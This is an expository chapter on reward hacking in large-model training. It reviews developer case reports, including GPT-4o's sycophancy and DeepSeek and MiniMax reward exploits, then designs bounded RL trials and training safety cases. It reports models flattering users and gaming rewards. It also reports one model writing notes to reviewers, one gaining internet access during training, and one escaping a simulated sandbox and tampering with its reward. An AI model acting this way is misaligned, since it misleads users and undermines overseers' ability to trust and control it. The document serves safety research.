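Most of the controlled runs used small policies or planted flaws. Developers of large models sometimes describe reward hacking in their own training, where the policies are bigger and several rewards act at once. Each account is a case report from an interested party. Outsiders can't repeat the run, and they rarely see the reward model or the results the developer left out.

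### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

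The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the votes probably added to the sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned votes into a reward. Users can't vote on responses generated during training, so presumably a model predicted their votes.

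Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how a combination can still fail. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the vote-based reward gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With 20% of the weight on votes, the candid answer scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.64. With 50%, the candid answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher whenever votes have more than 40% of the weight.

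Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small share of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the user data.

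The user data from OpenAI's A/B tests was a poor gold measure for this reward. The tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy trained partly to win votes should do well on a test that counts votes, whether or not its answers are better. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, and OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to them.

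Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to an early trial. These measures all examine a trained model. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine "core training techniques", without saying how. It could have used a perturbation test to examine the vote-based reward before training, for instance by comparing the reward's scores for answers that correct a user's mistake and answers that endorse it, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the reward would have failed.

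The cause also remains uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The vote-based reward plausibly contributed, but OpenAI gives no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, which would help separate its effect from those of the other changes.

### A taste for goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a much less harmful case in more detail. It reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the increases while checking user complaints about an overfamiliar tone, because a safety researcher asked to include the two words in the check. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI traced the cause only after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

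ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI took outputs generated during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't specify whether this reward came from a network trained on preferences or from a language model following written instructions.

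The comparison needs no gold labels, and a developer could run it on stored responses before training. But answers that mention a goblin are probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness, so the comparison can't isolate the word's effect. A perturbation test would isolate it, but the developer would first have to suspect that word. Running the comparison for every word in the stored responses could supply candidates.

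The habit also spread to contexts where the reward didn't apply. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and suggests a loop in which one model's rewarded outputs become training data for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction against this to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool.

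Controlled experiments support the idea that policies readily pick up verbal habits from a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a language-model judge that scored answers against written criteria. Policies exploited the judge's preferences for certain words and for self-praise on both datasets tested, but didn't always exploit biases of tone or format. But such an experiment covers only one training run, so it can't reproduce a habit passing from one generation of models to the next.

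### DeepSeek-R1 and its preference reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use learned rewards in the most heavily optimised part of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with GRPO using groups of 16 responses. Rewards for mathematics, code and logic came from rules and test cases. DeepSeek rejected both outcome and process reward models for these tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would require computation and complicate the pipeline. The paper reports no experiment to support this observation about reward hacking.

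General requests have no such rules, so DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the dataset. The reward model scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it.

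These precautions didn't prevent exploitation. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) has a chart of reward hacking spanning 700 training steps. The helpfulness reward rises while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. The main text warns that more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. At the first stage's batch size, 400 steps is at most about 205,000 responses. The main text doesn't explain how DeepSeek chose 400.

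Codeforces is an indirect gold measure for a helpfulness reward. The reward model was trained on questions that didn't require reasoning, so optimizing against it could have reduced programming ability while improving answers to ordinary questions. Human comparisons of those answers from early and late in the run would show whether they improved, but DeepSeek's discussion of the chart includes none.

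The final model did well after its limited exposure to the preference reward. Over the whole final stage, its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. Some of this improvement may have come from the first 1,300 steps, which did not use the preference reward. The Arena-Hard gain is also weaker evidence of improvement because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy may have learned to produce responses that score well under that format.

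A cap on steps is a form of early stopping, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the gold reward no more than early stopping did. DeepSeek used a weak KL penalty in the first stage (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. If it kept these settings in the final stage, as it kept most others, the cap probably did more than the penalty to limit exploitation.

Other groups have used learned rewards for reasoning, with mixed results. *FAPO* (2025) tested a reward for the proportion of correct steps, as judged by a generative reward model. It brought some early gains over the baseline, after which progress stalled because of reward hacking. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports three exploits:

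- The policy appended a different problem to its response. The reward model evaluated that problem instead of the real one and gave perfect scores, while test accuracy was near zero.
- When the average step score counted towards the reward, the policy split simple operations into many correct sub-steps.
- When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, the policy wrote the whole solution as a single step. A correct step in a five-step solution earned 0.2, and a correct single step earned 1.

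The second exploit is padding, which theory predicts when a process reward model's step scores are averaged. Yet in the same work, training with a learned process reward model beat training on the true answers in competition mathematics. DeepSeek's rule is therefore a reasonable precaution for a long training run, but it doesn't prove that learned rewards can't work for reasoning.

### Offline repairs that didn't hold

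MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports the closest thing to a direct test of offline methods. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a generative reward model for tasks that rules can't check. For questions with known answers, MiniMax measured the reward model's accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark. It also compared best-of-n, the share of problems for which the reward model's choice among n responses is right, with pass@n, the share for which at least one of the n responses is right. If pass@16 is 80% and best-of-16 is 72%, the reward model misses an available correct answer on 8% of the problems. For open-ended tasks, annotators compared responses without knowing their source, and MiniMax adjusted the reward model's instructions to improve accuracy and reduce bias.

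MiniMax's reward model preferred longer responses to better, shorter ones. To correct this, MiniMax diversified the training data, added adversarial examples and changed the reward model's architecture. It reports that offline evaluation and fixes made in advance "frequently failed" to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. It then monitored length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever responses grew without a gain in task success or depth of reasoning. Length alone would have been a poor sign of reward hacking, since the accuracy of the model being trained rose from 68% to 80% on AIME 2024 as its average responses grew beyond 20,000 tokens.

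MiniMax gives no figures for the failed repairs, so it's unclear whether the reward model still showed some length bias in offline tests, or passed them and then failed on the longer responses that training produced. The first would call for stricter offline tests, while the second would mean that even the strictest tests on the starting policy's responses aren't enough.

A controlled experiment shows that a frozen reward can produce this kind of growth. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward learned from example responses, using eight measured features, including length. With the reward frozen, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting the reward to the policy's new responses during training suppressed the growth. This supports MiniMax's decision to recalibrate, although including length as an explicit input makes it unusually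 easy for the policy to raise its reward by changing response length. Recalibration also changes what a score means, so developers can't treat the reward curve before and after it as a single trend.

A model can also find a new exploit after developers fix the first. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a generative reward model to write critiques, with a reward for matching critiques written by people. The first version of this reward measured recall, the share of the points in the human critiques that the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalises unmatched points. Late in a longer run, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward, a separate signal, fell. The researchers then told the judge, which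 compared the critiques, to check for repetition first.

### Whether the tests came first

| Account | Tests or precautions before the full run | Reported result | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Separate tests of each change | Each looked beneficial | The model's behaviour after release |
| Goblins | None described | None | Complaints from users, then an audit |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Repeated judgements, comparable lengths | No accuracy given for the reward model | Falling Codeforces performance |
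| MiniMax-M1 | Labelled benchmark, best-of-n, adversarial examples | No figures | Monitoring during training |

DeepSeek also tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before scaling up and calls the results promising, but it doesn't say whether that trial involved the preference reward. None of the four accounts describes a reward model that passed a stated threshold on the policy's own high-scoring responses and then failed in training. The accounts show that ordinary precautions are insufficient, but not how many of these failures a fuller set of offline tests would have caught.

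Even a large collection of such accounts would be misleading. Suppose a test catches 18 of 20 reward models that have a serious flaw. Developers repair or discard those 18 and have little reason to write about them. The other two go into training and fail publicly. Both had passed the test, so it looks useless to outsiders even though it caught 90% of the flawed models.

Publicity affects which failures become known. OpenAI's two accounts concern habits that users had already noticed. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, criticised OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o as "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one that followed. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, remarked on the goblin instruction the day before OpenAI explained it. Developers are less likely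 to explain an exploit if users don't recognise it or the model never reaches them.

Favourable reports are selective too, including Meta's statement that a separate reward model showed no divergence in Llama 2. Peer review helps a little. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the DeepSeek paper for *Nature*, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms. But reviewers can assess only the runs that a developer submits. To estimate how often a test works, outsiders would need to know how many reward models a developer tested, how many it rejected and what happened in every run that used the rest.

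## When a bounded reinforcement learning experiment is justified

MiniMax's offline repairs often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. Therefore, even after testing a reward model on stored responses, a developer still has reason to run a bounded experiment, which is a short trial run with limits fixed in advance.

A bounded reinforcement learning run can expose errors that appear only after repeated policy updates, such as the one-sentence answers that Tiwari and colleagues' policy learned to write. Unlike rejection sampling, it also uses the planned algorithm's advantage estimates, clipping and KL term.

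A reinforcement learning run takes more resources than necessary to find exploits that the starting policy already produces. Labeling a few dozen stored responses can expose them, as with the copied hints in the experiment by Moya, Thornley and Lin.

### Conditions for starting a run

Four conditions seem reasonable, though they rest on judgement and have not been tested as a protocol. The first is that the reward model has passed the tests that need less compute, or that those tests have left a specific question that only training can answer. For example, best-of-64 sampling might show no fall in accuracy, but the solutions it selects might be shorter than average. A training run can test whether repeated updates would keep shortening them until the reasoning disappears.

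The developer also needs a gold measure that is independent of the reward model. Without one, the developer cannot tell from the run whether the responses improved, because the proxy reward can rise either way.

The developer must be able to stop the run and discard everything it produced, including the trial policy's responses. Deleting the policy's weights doesn't help if its responses end up in the next dataset, as OpenAI suspects happened with the goblins.

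Finally, a bounded run is justified only if its result could change a decision. It saves nothing if the developer will start the full run regardless of the result. The expected saving must also exceed the cost of the bounded run. Suppose a full run costs 100 units, a bounded run with its labels costs 3, and a serious flaw would waste the full run. If the chance of a flaw is 20% and the bounded run would catch 60% of flaws, it saves 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 units on average. If earlier tests have cut the chance of a flaw to 2%, it saves only 1.2 units, which is less than it costs.

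### The design

The table lists the parts of the experiment in the order in which a developer would settle them.

| Part | Suggested setting | Published evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The planned policy with an adapter, or a smaller one from the same family | Razin and colleagues: a reward model can suit one starting policy and not another | That the substitute finds the same exploits |
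| Prompts | A fixed training set in the planned mix, and a separate fixed set for labelling | Bai and colleagues: mismatched conversations widened the gap between proxy and human scores | The size of each set |
| Limits | 200 updates of 512 responses, and a KL cap | Gao and colleagues: gold reward peaked at a similar KL for two policy sizes | The number of updates |
| Seeds | At least three | None for this number | All of it |
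| Checkpoints | Save ten, and label the start, middle and end first | Raychev and colleagues: a policy's rating peaked and then fell | The number and spacing |
| Gold labels | Random order, with checkpoint and proxy reward hidden | None specific to these runs | Ordinary good practice |
| Control reward | The same run with shuffled rewards | Lambert suggests a similar control for rejection sampling | That it transfers to online training |
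| Stopping rules | Written before the first update | Anthropic: reviewers wrongly dismissed some alarms | The thresholds |

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network. Training one takes fewer computing resources than updating the whole network, and the developer can still start from the planned policy and the responses it produces. Training a smaller policy takes even fewer resources, but it starts with different responses. Either substitute may lack the capacity to learn an exploit that the full policy could learn.

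Running several seeds is useful because the policy may learn an exploit in only some runs. If it learns the exploit in 30% of runs, the chance of missing it is 70% with one run, 34% with three and 17% with five.

For the control, the developer repeats the run but shuffles the proxy rewards among the responses in each group. Shuffling leaves the group's mean and standard deviation unchanged, so GRPO computes the same set of advantages but assigns them to responses at random. If the gold reward falls as far in this run as in the real one, noisy updates or a high learning rate are more likely to be the cause than the reward model's scores. A developer with more compute can add a run with a deliberate flaw in the reward, such as a bonus for ending every answer with a certain phrase. If the gold labels don't show the resulting decline, then finding no decline with the real reward is weak evidence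 that the reward model is sound.

Developers should write the stopping rules first because people explain away alarms. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Those environments mostly involved agents and not learned preference rewards, but a team that wants its reward model to work faces the same temptation. A workable set of rules is:

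- If the 95% confidence interval for the change in gold reward since the start lies entirely below zero while the proxy reward has risen, pause and label fresh responses from both checkpoints. If the fall appears again, end the experiment and reject this version of the reward model.
- If the run reaches its limit on updates or KL, end it, however promising the curves look.
- If the proxy reward collapses or the text breaks down, end the run and look for a fault in the optimisation before blaming the reward model.
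- Pass the reward model only if the interval rules out a fall larger than an agreed margin, such as 5 percentage points.

### How many labels a checkpoint needs

Suppose the gold label is right or wrong, and the developer labels n independent responses at each of two checkpoints. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

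When both rates are near 50%, this simplifies to √(0.5/n).

| Labels per checkpoint | Standard error of the difference | Smallest observed fall whose 95% interval excludes zero | True fall that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0 points | 9.8 points | 14 points |
| 800 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points | 7 points |
| 1,570 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 5 points |

With 200 labels per checkpoint, a developer can expect to detect a collapse but not a gradual decline. A true fall of 5 points would give a significant result only about 17% of the time. Using 800 labels would halve the standard error and raise that figure to about 50%.

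The pass rule is stricter than the stopping rule. If the measured success rate doesn't change between checkpoints, with 200 labels at each, the interval runs from −9.8 to +9.8 points, so the run can't pass if the allowed margin is 5 points. With 800 labels at each, the interval is ±4.9 points and the run just passes. Even then, a policy whose true success rate hadn't changed would pass only about half the time, because sampling error would often push the estimate slightly below zero.

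Using the same prompts at both checkpoints gives a more precise estimate of the change from the same number of labels. Suppose that, of 200 prompts, 15% go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 points, with a standard error of √((0.20 − 0.10²)/200), or 3.1 points, compared with 5 points if each checkpoint had different prompts. With 800 shared prompts, of which 10% change in each direction, the standard error is 1.6 points, and a policy with no net change in accuracy would pass with a 5-point margin about 88% of the time.

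Several responses to one prompt provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. If a developer labels four responses to each of 50 prompts, and the correlation between labels within a prompt is 0.5, the 200 labels carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference rises from 5 points to 7.9.

Repeated checks also cause false alarms. A single comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall when nothing has changed. With three seeds checked five times each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 32% if the comparisons were independent. The first stopping rule therefore calls for fresh labels before the developer rejects the reward model.

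Labelling responses from the middle and end of training for three seeds, plus one shared set from the starting policy, takes 1,400 labels at 200 per checkpoint or 5,600 at 800, not counting the control run. A developer could reduce the larger total to 3,800 by labelling 800 responses at the start and at each endpoint, but only 200 at each midpoint, where only a large fall would stop the run.

### Whether small runs predict large ones

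*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives a reason not to rely on small runs. It reports experiments with nine proxy rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. As the number of policy parameters increased by two to four orders of magnitude, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size. The proxies were written by hand, so the results bear on learned rewards only by analogy.

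In one traffic simulation, a policy controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was high average speed. Small policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp, so the more numerous highway cars kept moving quickly but the stopped car never completed its trip. A trial with a small policy would not have revealed this flaw in the reward.

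A proxy reward that passes a test with larger policies can still fail when a policy is trained for longer. The Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement caused no decline in true reward as policies grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained one policy for longer, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell.

Early correlations between the proxy and true rewards gave little protection against hacking either. In most of the simulations, the two were positively correlated even where hacking occurred, and the correlation was higher early on, less than 1% of the way through training, than at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector reached an AUC of 0.89 on a traffic task but only 0.45, worse than chance,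 on the pandemic task. Every detector they reported scored below 0.60 on at least one of the five tasks.

More recent results don't always show larger policies doing worse. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a 10% weight on negative answers ruined only the smaller of two policies. Yao and colleagues found that the hacking rate under a refusal-only reward fell as models grew. Those rewards were hand-written too. The most direct evidence for learned rewards comes from Gao and colleagues, who tested two policy sizes and found that gold reward peaked at a similar KL for both. Two sizes are too few to rule out an abrupt shift at a larger one.

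Results may not transfer between algorithms. In Yao and colleagues' stress test, the smallest model hacked the reward more often under RLOO and DAPO than under GRPO. The bounded run should therefore use the same algorithm, group size, normalisation and KL estimator as the planned run, even if its policy is smaller.

Run length is the hardest thing to scale down because an exploit can spread exponentially. Suppose the stock phrase that appears in one response in 10,000 always comes with a wrong answer, half of all other answers are right, and each update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.1.

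| Updates | Responses with the phrase | Gold success rate | Chance that 200 labels per checkpoint show a significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 49.9% | 3% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 49.4% | 3% |
| 75 | 11% | 44.4% | 20% |
| 100 | 58% | 21.0% | over 99% |

If a run ended at 75 updates, the average gold reward would probably not reveal a problem, although about 23 of the 200 labelled responses would contain the phrase. Comparing the phrases in the responses with those in the starting policy's responses would reveal it earlier. The growth rate is invented, and real growth would be irregular because only about one in 20 batches of 512 responses would contain the phrase at first.

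Developers of the largest models nonetheless rely on small runs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards from smaller-scale training and evaluations. The post doesn't report how well earlier small runs predicted large ones.

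### Run early or wait

The argument for running the experiment early is that some exploits appear only in training, so further offline testing has diminishing returns. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. In a later assessment of its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic acknowledged that pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment that severe. Both cases concern agents rather than reward models, but they support the general point that a system can pass the available tests and then fail in use.

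The opposing argument is that a clean short run gives false confidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had a tendency to hack its rewards that the company didn't detect until late in training. If a trial catches 60% of serious flaws and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a clean result lowers a 20% chance of a flaw to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 9.5\%$$

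That roughly halves the risk, which is useful but far from a guarantee. A team that treats it as a guarantee may monitor the full run less closely and end up worse off than if it had skipped the trial.

This is a stronger argument against overstating a clean result than against running the experiment. Waiting gives the developer no information about repeated updates. The developer can avoid much of the false confidence by stating the result's limits, for example "no fall larger than 5 points within 200 updates of GRPO on these prompts", and by keeping the same gold checks in the full run.

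Running a reinforcement learning experiment before the tests that need little compute is harder to justify. A reward model that accepts empty answers during training will also accept them in a test on stored responses, where the training settings can't be the cause.

### Demanding a written safety case

A stricter view is that nobody should start or continue a run without first writing down why it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the requirement to development, which it defines to include training and fine-tuning, so a safety case can precede a training run as well as a release.

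OpenAI adopted this position for its most advanced models in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

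The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. They recommend reviewing training datasets by hand and with AI agents, tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and setting thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested.

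*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI plans to review each safety case. A second team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must start its plan to pause every affected run.

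By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release, along with frontier training without live internet access. One reason for this caution was an incident on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an account of that post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

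Anthropic's account gives more detail on the conditions for pausing and restarting training. In February 2026, it noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review. After the summer's incidents, it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks.

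The rollback is good evidence for saving checkpoints often, even in a text-only run. The company caught the problem by noticing odd habits in the text, and a recent checkpoint limited the loss to three days. The company doesn't say whether the honesty reward came from a learned reward model, a written rubric or a rule.

To test what would happen without such precautions, Anthropic also deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tasks, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Another language model simulated every tool call, so the attacks reached no real system. A developer who needs to study a policy that is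 likely to misbehave could simulate its tool calls in the same way.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz considered OpenAI's planned new procedures a large advance on current practice if the company fully implemented them, but he didn't know whether they would be enough. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed that all companies should prove they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

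Both companies wrote these rules mainly for agents that run code and use networks, whose trial runs can harm outsiders before anyone reads the results. In a text-only run, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them and no software acts on them. If the developer keeps the policy and its responses out of other systems, a failure would mainly waste computation and produce misleading conclusions. Requiring the full procedure for a 200-update text-only run would discourage a test that takes little compute without preventing much harm.

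A short safety case is still worth writing, and one page can cover the question, the gold measure, the limits, the stopping rules, who can end the run and what will happen to its outputs. It also takes little effort to have a colleague argue in writing, before the run, that the reward model will fail in a way the trial can't detect. The colleague may suggest another perturbation test or a longer run. If the policy gains access to tools, the developer needs containment, live monitoring and a much fuller safety case before the first update, even for a short run.

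### Choosing the next step

The thresholds in this table are judgements, and a developer should adjust them to the cost of labels and the planned length of the full run.

| Evidence so far | Next step | Result that would stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores only | Score empty, padded and corrupted versions of the policy's own responses | The reward model often prefers empty or corrupted answers to sound ones |
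| Perturbation tests passed | Run best-of-n and collect gold labels for the winners | Gold reward falls at a small n, such as 8 or 16 |
| Gold reward rises under best-of-n | Check agreement within groups at the planned GRPO settings | Proxy and gold advantages agree no more often than chance |
| Offline tests passed, but no independent gold measure | Find one before training | No affordable measure exists |
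| All four conditions met, text-only policy | Start the bounded run and its control | Gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, and fresh labels confirm it |
| Bounded run finished, but proxy reward hardly moved | Check the reward variance, learning rate and β, then repeat once | The proxy reward still hardly moves |
| Gold reward fell equally with real and shuffled rewards | Repair the optimisation and repeat both runs | The real run still falls after the control has become stable |
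| Bounded run ruled out a fall larger than the margin | Extend training in stages, with gold labels at each | A confirmed fall at any stage |
| Policy can run code or use a network | Complete the safety case and test containment first | A containment failure, or an alert that nobody can explain |
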